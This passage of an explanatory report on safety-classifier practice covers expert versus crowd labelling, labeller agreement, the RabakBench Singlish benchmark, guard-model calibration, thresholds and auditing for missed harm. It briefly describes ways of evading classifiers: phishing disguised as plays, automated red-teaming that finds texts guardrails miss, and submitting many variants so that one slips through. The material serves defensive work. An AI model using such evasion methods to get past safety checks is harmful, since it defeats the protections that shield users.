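The team splits the experts' labels at random into a training set and a test set. It fine-tunes the model on the training set, then uses the test set to compute Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) among the experts and between the model and the experts. The fine-tuned model begins the next round. The team stops when the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or when further rounds bring no improvement. Krause and Chang prefer kappa to precision and recall because those need a correct label for every ad, and even policy experts disagree about some ads.

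This selection rule can still miss a new kind of attack. If the writing-assistant company's classifier labels every phishing play harmless, no nearby prompts have opposite labels, so there are no pairs to review. The company could fix this by adding the red-teamers' plays to the pool with their human labels. Each play would then form a pair with the nearest prompt that the classifier had labelled harmless, and some of those prompts would be real attacks.

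### A few hundred expert labels

Google tested the method on two tasks and two sizes of its Gemini Nano model, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers, around 95% of them harmless. The last four rows of the table give each model's kappa with the experts.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
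| Expert-labelled training examples | 400 to 450 | about 250 |
| Expert-labelled test examples | about 250 | about 150 |
| Rounds | 6 | 5 |
| Kappa between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Kappa between crowdworkers and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

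The larger model's kappa rose by 55–65% with expert labels. The smaller model did about as well with a few hundred expert labels as with 100,000 crowd labels. Krause and Chang call a kappa above 0.4 generally acceptable, and the smaller model stayed far below that, so the expert labels saved labour but didn't produce a usable classifier. The model may be too small for these tasks.

The experiment changed three things at once. Experts replaced crowdworkers, pairs near the boundary replaced ordinary ads, and the share of bad ads rose from about 5% to about 40%. Any of these could have produced much of the gain. The models may also have needed far fewer than the 100,000 crowd labels, just as models in some of Kirk and colleagues' tests needed far fewer than 20,000. Training on a few thousand randomly chosen crowd labels would have shown how much of Google's reduction in labels came from its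 method.

The test sets are also small. If the model and the experts each label 40% of the items as bad, a kappa of 0.38 on 150 items has a margin of error of about 0.15, as large as the gain on the harder task. The gain on the easier task is more certain. All the test items came from the pairs, so the kappas measure performance on confusing ads, and a model could get worse on obvious ads without its kappa falling.

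In these experiments, Google used between 220 and 400 times fewer training labels, which Krause and Chang round up to three orders of magnitude. The "10,000x" in their title refers to larger models in production, which they say needed up to four orders of magnitude less data for the same or better quality. They don't give the sizes of those datasets or the models' scores, so outsiders can't check Google's claim.

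The saving also depends on careful labelling. Krause and Chang found that labels needed a kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowd labels reliably. This can't be a sharp cut-off, since the larger model improved on the harder task with labels at 0.78. But 0.8 is a demanding standard for a safety team, and agreement among the people who labelled the *WildGuard* test set was well below it.

Using experts doesn't necessarily make the method expensive. Two experts rated each item, so the easier task took about 1,300 expert judgements, including those for testing. These cost less than 100,000 crowd labels as long as one expert judgement costs less than about 77 crowd labels.

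### Why a model can exceed the experts' agreement

Krause and Chang treat the kappa between experts as the ceiling for a model. Whether it is one depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose half the items are harmful and each of two experts makes random, independent mistakes on 5% of them. They agree on 90.5% of items, for a kappa of 0.81. A model that made no mistakes would agree with each expert on 95%, for a kappa of 0.90. In this simple case,

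highest model–expert kappa = √(expert–expert kappa)

A team that stopped at 0.81 would therefore give up some improvement. But if the experts disagree because they read the policy differently, a model that keeps improving on one expert's labels will eventually move away from the other's. The distinction made no difference in Google's experiments because every model levelled off well below the experts.

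It is hard to tell whether a model has levelled off. Six rounds add about 250 test items in total, or roughly 40 per round, and a kappa computed on 40 items can easily be off by 0.2. Also, if the new items come from pairs that the latest model confuses, the test gets harder each round, and kappa can stay flat while the model improves. A separate, fixed test set would show whether that was happening.

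### Language models as annotators

Google could call on experts, but people who can judge harmful text are scarce for many languages, so a team may want language models to do most of the labelling. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes RabakBench, a set of texts for testing safety classifiers in Singapore, where many people speak Singlish, an English-based creole that draws on Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Researchers at GovTech, the government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design used language models to write, label and translate much of the set, and people checked the models' work.

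Some of the texts came from local web forums, either unchanged or reworded as requests to an AI system. Others came from automated red-teaming of five guardrails, including LionGuard, a moderation classifier made for Singapore. An attacking model wrote a Singlish text, the guardrail classified it, and a second model used the result to advise the attacker on its next attempt. The attacks aimed to find both harmful texts that the guardrail missed and harmless texts that it wrongly flagged. The second model was told to suggest switching between the two goals whenever the attacker got stuck. Red-team data usually lack harmless texts written in the style of attacks, and this method supplies them. A human reviewer then removed texts that made no sense or didn't fit local usage.

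An attacker's opinion of its own text isn't a reliable label, as Redwood found with its contractors. To choose better annotators, the team had six people fluent in Singlish label 50 examples in six categories, such as hate, insults and self-harm, and then had six language models label the same examples. It compared them with a method called the Alt-Test, which leaves out one person at a time. For each example, it checks whether the model's labels match those of the other five people at least as well as the absent person's do. The model's score is

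advantage = average over people of (examples where the model does at least as well / all examples)

Ties count in the model's favour. If everyone, including the model, gives the same labels to 40 of the 50 examples, and the model matches or beats the absent person on only 3 of the other 10, it still scores 86%. A high score may therefore mean most examples were easy.

The team chose Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose kappas with the human consensus were 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68. The paper's abstract reports slightly higher agreement, 0.70 to 0.80. On 50 examples, a kappa of 0.70 could easily be off by 0.1 or more, so neither that discrepancy nor the order of the three models matters much. If the team used the same 50 examples to choose the models and to compute their kappas, the kappas are slightly inflated. They aren't directly comparable with Google's, because a consensus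 of six people contains less random error than one expert's label.

All three models then labelled every text, and the majority decided each category. Voting removes mistakes that only one model makes. If each were right 85% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But models trained on similar text are likely to misread the same slang, and if two of them make the same mistake, the majority label is wrong.

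### Checking translations and reading the results

The team translated the 1,341 Singlish texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, which brought the total to 5,364. Ordinary translation systems tend to soften abusive language, and a softened text may no longer match its label. Singapore-based language professionals therefore chose or wrote 20 translations for each language in workshops, and the team used these as examples in its prompts. It tested four language models by comparing the embeddings of original and translated texts, and by translating the results back into Singlish.

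GPT-4o mini did best overall. The similarity between its translations and the originals was 69.5 for Chinese and 72.8 for Malay, compared with 66.6 and 72.9 for the human-verified translations. In Tamil, even the human-verified translations scored only 30.8, so the measure is of little use for judging translation quality in that language. A second group of language experts rated a sample of the final translations from 1 to 5, and the Chinese and Malay ones scored within 0.2 points of the human-verified versions.

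Every translation kept the label of its Singlish original. The checks on meaning and tone support this, but they don't replace asking Tamil readers whether they find the Tamil text harmful, because an insult can keep its meaning and still be milder or worse in another language.

On the finished benchmark, the F1 scores of 13 guardrails, averaged over the four languages, ranged from 21.5% for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails to 82.3% for Qwen3Guard. The guardrail from *WildGuard* scored 78.9% in Singlish but 2.3% in Tamil, a gap too large for labelling errors to explain. The higher scores are less impressive than they seem because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 87%, higher than any tested guardrail's average. The team also used four of the guardrails as targets when generating attacks, so the benchmark contains texts chosen because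 one of those four had failed. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which averaged 81.7%, had the advantage of receiving the benchmark's own category definitions as its policy.

### What low agreement can mean

The pattern of disagreement between labellers often shows why they disagree, which a single low kappa can't do. Suppose five labellers have an average pairwise kappa of 0.5. The table gives three ways this could happen.

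| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Four labellers agree well, and the fifth disagrees with all of them | Carelessness, or a rule that one person has misunderstood | Audit and retrain that person, then relabel their items |
| All five agree well except in one category | An unclear policy | Rewrite the rule, add examples and relabel that category |
| Three labellers agree with one another and so do the other two, but the groups disagree | A difference of values or of background knowledge | Find out which it is, and have whoever is responsible for the policy settle disputes over values |

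To test for carelessness, a team can give labellers some of their earlier items again without telling them. Someone who often reverses their own labels is either not paying attention or working with a vague rule. Auditors can then concentrate on the items most likely to be wrong. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation*, a study at Apple, used a model to predict labelling errors and sent auditors the tasks most likely to contain them first. For a music-streaming application, this made auditing 40% more efficient at correcting errors.

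If labellers pay attention but still disagree, the policy may not cover the case. Rules may have to be as specific as RabakBench's instruction to label derogatory remarks about sexuality as insults, not hate. The team based its list of protected traits on Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, which don't include sexuality. A labeller used to another company's policy would probably choose hate. That labeller and one following RabakBench's instructions could be equally careful and even share the same values, so they need an explicit rule for such remarks, not retraining in how to recognise abuse.

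Labellers who seem to disagree about values may only differ in what they know. Chua and colleagues mention that Singlish speakers express frustration with a phrase about jumping onto the train tracks. Most guardrails flag it as severe self-harm, and a labeller from elsewhere might do the same. A compromise between local and outside labellers would be a mistake, because the outsiders have misunderstood the phrase. The team should give such texts to people who know the dialect.

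Labellers may understand the text and the rule in the same way and still disagree because their values differ. One may consider a joke about a religion offensive while another considers it ordinary satire. More training will only teach one of them to give the other's answer. If the policy is meant to reflect what the company's users find acceptable, that answer may be wrong for many of those users.

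### Keeping disagreement or settling it

Most training sets reduce several people's answers to one label. Korn and Welty (2026) point out in *Building better AI benchmarks* that this discards information about how contested each label is. If all five people call one prompt harmful and only three of them call another harmful, a majority vote labels both harmful. A classifier trained on the shares, 1.0 and 0.6, could learn to give the second prompt a lower score, and the company could send such prompts to a person instead of blocking them. Keeping the individual votes also lets a team check whether the people targeted by a kind of speech are always outvoted, as some of the research that Markov and colleagues cite would suggest.

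The argument for one enforceable policy is that users need consistent decisions. In *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (2024), Wallace and Dogra observe that inconsistent enforcement frustrates honest advertisers, while dishonest ones exploit it by submitting many similar ads, hoping some get through. If each version of a forbidden ad had an independent 10% chance of approval, an advertiser who submitted 20 versions would have an 88% chance of getting at least one approved. The same tactic works against a safety classifier that treats near-identical prompts differently.

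Google has also tried to make decisions on similar ads more uniform. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model reviews one representative ad from each cluster and its decision applies to the rest. This saves computing and removes arbitrary differences within a cluster, but a wrong decision affects every ad in it.

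A team can combine the two approaches by storing each person's vote and still enforcing a single rule when a user sends a message. The team can then see from the votes which parts of the rule are contested, and if the company later changes the rule, the team can find the affected examples without starting again. For severe and clearly defined harms, such as instructions for making a weapon, a majority of lay opinions shouldn't decide the label, because an expert applying the written policy is more likely to be right.

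### How many people should label each item

Keeping labellers' disagreements in the data is useful only if enough people have labelled each item to reveal them. Suppose 60% of qualified labellers would call a prompt harmful. Two labellers chosen at random would give the same label 52% of the time, so about half of such prompts would look uncontroversial. The majority would call the prompt harmless 35% of the time with three labellers, and about 25% of the time even with eleven. Extra labellers make little difference to clear cases, because if 95% of people agree, a majority of three is wrong less than 1% of the time.

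Pandita, Korn, Welty and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). They used a simulator based on real ratings of subjective material, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity by 17,280 people and 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety by 123 people. The simulator compared two models designed to differ and tested whether the comparison would detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They tried thousands of combinations, from 100 to 50,000 items and from 1 to 500 raters per item.

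One, three or five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often took more than ten. The best way to divide ratings between items and raters per item depended on the measure. Adding items was better for measuring how often a model matched the majority, while adding raters was better for comparing the model with the whole range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if divided well, but more ratings could still give unreliable results if divided badly.

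These findings are about comparing models on a test set, not about training a classifier. They also don't mean that Google's ad team was wrong to use pairs of experts, since its experts were applying one policy and the simulated raters were expressing a range of opinions. A safety team that can collect 1,000 ratings might have two people label most items and ten people label each item in a random subset of, say, 50. The subset would show how much disagreement the pairs were missing. Adding raters only where the first two disagree takes fewer ratings, but it misses the contested items on which they happen to agree.

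### What to track over time

A team that retrains its classifier every month also needs to know whether its labels are changing. An overall kappa is too coarse, because good agreement on common categories can hide a sharp drop in a rare one. The team can learn more by computing kappa separately for each category, comparing labellers with each other, labellers with an expert, and the classifier with the expert. If two labellers agree with each other but not with the expert, they probably share a misunderstanding. If the labellers still agree with the expert but the classifier no longer does, the classifier needs new training data rather than new labelling instructions.

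Agreement on new items can fall because the items are harder or because the labelling has changed. In Vidgen and colleagues' project, it probably fell because the attacks became subtler. To tell the two causes apart, a team can have people relabel the same fixed set every month. If agreement with the original labels holds steady on that set but falls on new items, the items have changed. If it falls on the fixed set too, either the labellers are applying the policy differently or the policy has changed.

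The direction of the changes matters as well as the number. For example, in a fixed set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, 20 labels might differ from the originals this month. If ten moved each way, the labellers are probably just making mistakes, but if 18 moved from harmless to harmful, the labellers have almost certainly become stricter. Kappa with the original labels is 0.80 in both cases, so a team that watches only kappa would miss the difference.

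The team should mix the fixed set's items into ordinary work so that labellers don't recognise them, and keep them out of the training data. When the policy changes, an expert has to review the affected labels, since an outdated answer key would make correct labelling look like drift. The set also needs to be large enough to detect drift. With 200 items, half of them harmful, a kappa of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so a small monthly drop may be due to chance. Getting that precision for each of six categories takes about 1,200 items, which is too many for most teams to relabel every month, but they could check the rarest or most dangerous categories monthly and rotate the others.

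Language models that label data need the same monitoring, because a new model version or a small edit to the prompt can change their labels. Pinterest uses one to estimate what share of each day's views went to content that broke a given policy. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), the model labels a daily sample of viewed content, and the company validates the model against a gold set of items with trusted labels. Without this check, Pinterest could mistake a stricter model for a rise in harmful content.

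### Choosing items for checking a model judge

Experts can check only a small part of what a model labels, and a small random sample may contain unusually easy or difficult items. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) try to choose a more typical sample by using other language models as stand-ins for people.

Suppose a team wants to know how well its judge agrees with experts but can get only 20 expert labels. The judge and several other models first label the whole pool, and the team measures the average agreement between the judge and the other models, say 0.70. The team then draws 20 random samples of 20 items each and measures the same agreement within each sample. A sample with agreement of 0.69 would be more typical of the pool than one with 0.55 or 0.82. The experts label the sample whose agreement is closest to 0.70, and the team uses their agreement with the judge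 on that sample as its estimate for the whole pool.

The researchers tested this with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, mostly of the quality of stories, summaries and medical texts. On average, the estimates were 18.7% closer to the true value than those from random samples, and the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy. In one medical example, it would have needed 25 expert labels instead of 50. At five minutes a label and $500 an hour, that saves about $1,042.

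The method is less dependable in a single use than these averages suggest. Over 40 repeated trials, its average error was lower than random sampling's in 83.8% of comparisons, but in individual trials its error was lower only 53.8% of the time. The advantage was largest with 5 or 10 labels, and by 50 labels each method had the lower error about equally often. A team that runs the check once a month would see some benefit over many months but might see none in a given month.

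Unell and colleagues didn't test Cohen's kappa or safety labels. Krippendorff's alpha, the closest to kappa of their four measures, showed the smallest improvement, at 9.1%. The method also assumes that a sample representative of agreement among the models is representative of agreement between people and the judge. New attacks may break that assumption. If all the models miss the phishing hidden in plays, they agree perfectly on those prompts, and their labels can't show that a sample without any plays is unrepresentative. The experts would then need to check some confirmed red-team attacks too, with those results reported separately.

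## Calibration of safety classifiers, thresholds and missed harm

A team can use agreement between labellers to judge whether its labels are reliable, but it needs to check the classifier's scores separately. A classifier trained on good labels can rank texts well and still assign 99% confidence to predictions that are right only 80% of the time. Such errors matter whenever a team treats scores as probabilities, for example when deciding which messages to block, send to a reviewer or label next.

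### How well guard models are calibrated

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. It measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and the share of verdicts that were right. The researchers consider an error above 10% poor. The average error for prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard, and for responses from 11.4% to 28.0%.

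Most of the models were overconfident. On the WildGuard test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. Their mistakes were also lopsided. Llama Guard, for example, missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts in that set but wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

Calibration was worse under attack. On prompts disguised by jailbreak methods, the six models that can judge prompts had calibration errors between 34.9% and 69.3%. Errors on the responses to those attacks were lower, between 12.1% and 30.8%, perhaps because a disguised prompt differs more from the training data than the response it produces. WildGuard had the lowest prompt error, 34.9%, but overconfidence can't account for most of it, because an F1 of 92.8% on the same attacks means that at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong. Either WildGuard was often right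 with low confidence, or the two figures don't cover the same verdicts.

Some classifiers' scores for a response depend partly on whether the prompt was harmful. When Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a blank, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after harmless prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in newer models. When they paired the same safe answers with harmful prompts instead of harmless ones, the share that Qwen3Guard called unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. The share barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging prompts and responses.

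Lek and colleagues also measured the calibration of 12 released guard models on seven test sets. The average error was 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 12.7% for its successor Llama Guard 4, and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard, even though Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones. These figures aren't evidence of progress since 2024, even though they are lower than those reported then. On the three sets of prompts that both studies used, Lek's errors for Llama Guard 3 are about half of Liu's for the same model. A team should therefore compare calibration errors only within one study, or measure them itself.

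An average error can also hide a few extreme mistakes. Negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), makes them visible. The loss is 0.69 when the correct label gets a probability of 0.5, and 6.9 when it gets 0.001. Llama Guard 4 averaged 1.69 on this measure and Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.47, a much wider gap than between their calibration errors.

Training can improve calibration too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be less sensitive to changes in wording cut their calibration error by 35–40% on a benchmark of responses. The 8-billion-parameter version still had an error of about 23% afterwards.

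### Correcting scores after training

Adjusting a classifier's scores takes less work than retraining it. In temperature scaling, a team uses labelled examples to choose a number T, then divides the log-odds of each score by T. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.09, and a score of 0.5 stays the same.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The team gives the model a blank input and treats any preference for one label as bias. If the model gives the blank input a 90% probability of being safe, the method multiplies the odds of harm by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, for every real input. Batch calibration instead estimates the bias from the model's average prediction on a batch of real inputs. The table shows how each method changed the average calibration error for prompts in Liu and colleagues' tests.

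| Guard model | Probability of "safe" for a blank prompt | Original error | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 29.4% | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 53.1% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
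| WildGuard | 99.5% | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts, but their choice of benchmarks probably explains part of this result. Two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, and for most of these models the method raises the harm score of every prompt. On the two sets with the largest share of harmless prompts, both collected from real users, it made Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 worse. Llama Guard 3's error on OpenAI's moderation data, for example, rose from 13.9% to 28.3%. The method harmed WildGuard's results most because WildGuard gives a blank input a very low harm score. The method therefore multiplies WildGuard's odds of harm by 199, which turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67. In ordinary traffic, where almost everything is harmless, this would flag far too many harmless prompts.

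Temperature scaling is less risky because it never moves a score across 0.5. It reduced calibration error for responses in eight of the nine models, all except MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident to begin with. The gains were mostly small, but the researchers had chosen every temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts unlike most of the other test sets. A smaller set of 100 examples from WildGuard's own training data worked better for Llama Guard, lowering its calibration error on the matching test prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using XSTest.

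These methods remain standard. *UniGuard* uses temperature and contextual calibration as baselines, along with Thermometer, which trains a second model to predict the right temperature for each task. A model whose scores are already fairly well calibrated may need less correction. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images whose calibration error fell from 4.3% to 1.5% when its scores were adjusted with a single temperature.

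### Correcting for enriched training data

No temperature can fix scores that are too high because the training data contained too much harm. That takes a shift in the odds, which follows from Bayes' rule. For a text x,

odds of harm = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the share of texts that are harmful. The first factor measures how much more typical x is of harmful texts than of harmless ones. LLaDA-Guard, the model that Lek and colleagues built, estimates this factor directly by hiding some of the words and checking whether the label "unsafe" or "safe" makes them easier to predict. It then assumes that half of all texts are harmful. Most classifiers learn both factors together, so their scores include the share of harmful texts in the training set.

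If that share is the only thing that differs in deployment, the first factor stays the same and the team can replace the second:

corrected odds = original odds × [π_d / (1 − π_d)] / [π_t / (1 − π_t)]

Here π_t is the share in training and π_d the share in deployment. With OpenAI's figures of 40% and 3.4%, the odds are 0.667 in training and 0.0352 in deployment, so the ratio of deployment odds to training odds is 0.053. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 0.053 and the corrected score is 0.05. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.32. The original score has to reach 0.95 before the text is as likely to be harmful as harmless.

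The assumption holds if a team labels random traffic, keeps all the harmful texts and discards most of the harmless ones at random. It fails if the team selects texts by score, which is partly how OpenAI reached 40%. Suppose 1,000 texts in the pool score about 0.5 and half of them are harmful. If the team labels them all, half are harmful in the training set, as in traffic. A classifier can correctly learn to score such texts 0.5, and the formula would then wrongly reduce the score to 0.05. The example with OpenAI's figures therefore illustrates the arithmetic but isn't an estimate of how wrong OpenAI's scores were.

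Red-team data break the assumption in another way, because the attacks differ from the harmful texts that ordinary users send. A team with mixed data can instead fit a temperature and a shift in the odds to labelled random traffic. At a base rate of 3.4%, 2,000 random texts contain about 68 harmful ones, which is enough to estimate both numbers roughly. For much rarer harms, the team would need to oversample high-scoring texts and weight the sample to correct for this.

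### How bad calibration misdirects labelling

Uncertainty sampling selects the wrong texts if the scores are shifted. Where the correction above applies, texts that score 0.5 are about 95% likely to be harmless, and texts with an even chance of being harmful score 0.95. A team that labels texts scoring 0.5 to find hard cases will mostly read easy ones.

Overconfidence can also distort selection when a team compares scores from several categories. If a classifier's self-harm scores are more extreme than its hate scores, equally doubtful texts will look less uncertain in the self-harm category. A shared labelling budget will then go mostly to hate texts. Scaling each category's scores with a separate temperature removes this distortion.

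Uncertainty sampling has little to rank when almost all of a classifier's scores are at 0 or 1. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons before its verdict were at these extremes. At that rate, a pool of 100,000 texts would have about 200 with scores in between.

Recalibration doesn't help a team find an attack that the classifier confidently labels safe. Temperature scaling can raise the attack's score from 0.01 to 0.09, but it preserves the order of scores, so the attack keeps its place in the queue. Lek and colleagues count mistakes made with more than 90% confidence. Counting these separately for each group of red-team attacks would show a team where its selection rule is least likely to find more examples.

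### Setting a threshold under a false-positive budget

With calibrated scores, the best threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrong block. If a miss is k times as bad, blocking a text with probability p of being harmful is worthwhile when kp exceeds 1 − p, which puts the threshold at 1 / (1 + k). For k = 19, the threshold is 0.05. Applying that threshold to the uncorrected scores from the 40% training set would be a serious mistake. If the correction applies, a text that scores 0.05 has only about a 0.3% chance of being harmful, and the team would wrongly block about 360 texts at that score for each harmful one it caught.

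Few teams can quantify the harm from a miss, so they often set a limit on wrong blocks and maximize recall within it. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches 9 of them and wrongly blocks about 1,000 harmless exchanges. For half of its blocks to be right, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%.

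To set a threshold for a false-positive budget of 0.1%, the team can score 100,000 random exchanges and find the score that only 100 harmless ones exceed. At this base rate the sample contains about one harmful exchange, so people only need to check the few hundred highest scores. The true false-positive rate will probably be between 0.08% and 0.12%. With 10,000 exchanges, only 10 harmless ones would exceed the threshold, and the true rate could be from 0.05% to 0.18%. The team can also compare a retrained classifier's recall fairly with the old one's by setting both to the same false-positive rate.

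This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but the scores must differ from one another. If 1.5% of harmless texts all score exactly 1, a team willing to block at most 1% of harmless texts can't find a threshold that blocks only some of those texts.

Reasoning before a verdict seems to make a safety classifier miss more harm when false positives must be kept rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a classifier and tested it with and without written reasoning on nine benchmarks. With reasoning and the usual threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of harmful texts but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When the researchers limited false positives to 1% of harmless texts, it caught only 13.8% of harmful ones. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same limit, although its overall accuracy was lower.

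Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even when the model was wrong. In one example, a model first gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% after reasoning. Na reports a similar result for the guard with polarised scores, which kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The same problem could affect policy-reading models that reason, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, when they are used to block messages automatically, though neither study tested that model. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from the two modes kept much of the strength of each. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked poorly compared with using its label probabilities, and on several datasets it gave zero recall at the 1% limit.

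Even a limit of 1% wrong blocks is loose for a large service, since it allows 10,000 per million exchanges. A default threshold can produce far more. In tests at a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard, which checks an answer after every sentence, stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

A second check can make a small budget easier to meet. Suppose the service sends its 1,009 flagged exchanges to a slower model that recognises 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the service catches about 8 harmful exchanges a day and wrongly blocks about 10. In practice it will wrongly block more than that, because the two models will often misjudge the same harmless texts. Calibrated scores help to decide which cases need the slower check. When Na let ResponseGuard abstain on the half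 of its cases with the lowest confidence, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Another model might be able to review half of a service's traffic, which would be too much for people.

### Estimating how much harm gets through

Auditing flagged texts makes false positives easy to find, but the harmful texts that the classifier missed are in the unflagged traffic. A team that audits mostly flagged texts can therefore badly overestimate the classifier's recall.

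Suppose a different service flags 1,000 of its 1,000,000 exchanges. Experts audit 200 of the flagged ones and find 100 harmful. They also audit 1,000 of the 999,000 unflagged ones and find 1 harmful. The classifier flagged 100 of the 101 harmful exchanges they found, which suggests a recall of 99%. But the experts read one in 5 of the flagged exchanges and only one in 999 of the others. Weighting each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection gives

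recall = (100 × 5) / (100 × 5 + 1 × 999) = 500 / 1,499 ≈ 33%

The estimate is now unbiased enough to be useful, but it is based on a single missed exchange. Finding 1 missed exchange in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.0025% to 0.56%, at 95% confidence. The unflagged traffic could contain from 25 to 5,550 harmful exchanges, so recall could be between about 8% and 95%.

The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors fails here because it gives a lower limit of minus one harmful exchange. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares better methods for searches that must find nearly everything, such as document searches in a lawsuit. Exact intervals, like the one above, contain the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level, but they are often wider than necessary. Good approximate intervals can contain it about as often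 as stated.

Auditing all 1,000 flagged exchanges would hardly narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones. If the experts instead audited 10,000 unflagged exchanges and found 10 harmful, the estimate would still be 33%, but the interval would narrow to 21% to 51%.

Sampling by score can save some of this work. Suppose 9,000 of the unflagged exchanges score above 0.1, and the experts audit 500 of those and 500 of the other 990,000. They find 50 harmful exchanges in the higher group and none in the lower. The higher group therefore contains about 900 harmful exchanges, which rules out a recall much above 43%. But finding none in 500 is compatible with a rate of about 3/500, or 0.6%, so the lower group could contain almost 6,000 more, and recall could be as low as 7%. Scores help find the misses that the classifier was unsure about, but only a large audit can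 rule out a large number of confident misses.

Pinterest uses a smoother version of this method to draw the daily sample for its estimate of views of policy-breaking content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* explains that an item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant. The constant ensures that even items with very low scores can be selected. Pinterest then divides each item's contribution by its selection probability, so a change in the risk model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

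Very uneven weights can waste most of an audit. Pinterest monitors this with the effective sample size:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

A sample of 100 items with a weight of 10 each and one item with a weight of 1,000 has an effective size of about 4, because the heavy item dominates the estimate. When Pinterest sets up sampling for a new policy, it therefore looks for the settings that find the most violations while keeping the effective sample size above a minimum.

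### Choosing test examples with a model

Active learning creates the same bias when a team reuses its selected labels as a test set. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, point out that a model tested on the examples it is least sure about will look worse than it is, and that the effect is stronger for overconfident models. They remove the bias by choosing examples at random with unequal probabilities and weighting each one's error by

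v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where N is the size of the pool, M the number of labels, m the example's place in the order of selection and q its probability of being the next choice. Under plain random sampling every weight is 1. If the labels are a small part of the pool, an example that was twice as likely to be chosen as under random sampling gets a weight of about 0.5, and one that was a tenth as likely gets about 10.

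The weights work only if every text in the pool has some chance of being selected. A rule that always takes the texts scored closest to 0.5 gives the rest no chance, and no weight can make up for texts that never appear. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) suggests choosing texts at random a fixed share of the time. If that share is 10%, every text is at least a tenth as likely to be chosen as under random sampling, so no weight goes much above 10.

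The same weights can correct the training data. Farquhar and colleagues found that this correction helped simple models such as linear regression but could be useless or harmful for neural networks, which sometimes benefit from training on a biased selection. A safety team should therefore record the selection probability of every label and use it for testing, even if not for training.

The best test examples are those the classifier is likely to get wrong, but its own confidence scores are a poor way to find the mistakes it makes confidently. Kossen and colleagues recommend using a different model to choose test examples and retraining that model as test labels arrive. In some of their experiments, random forests, which combine many decision trees, helped choose test examples for neural networks. A safety team could use a guard model from another developer in the same way.

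### When the auditors make mistakes

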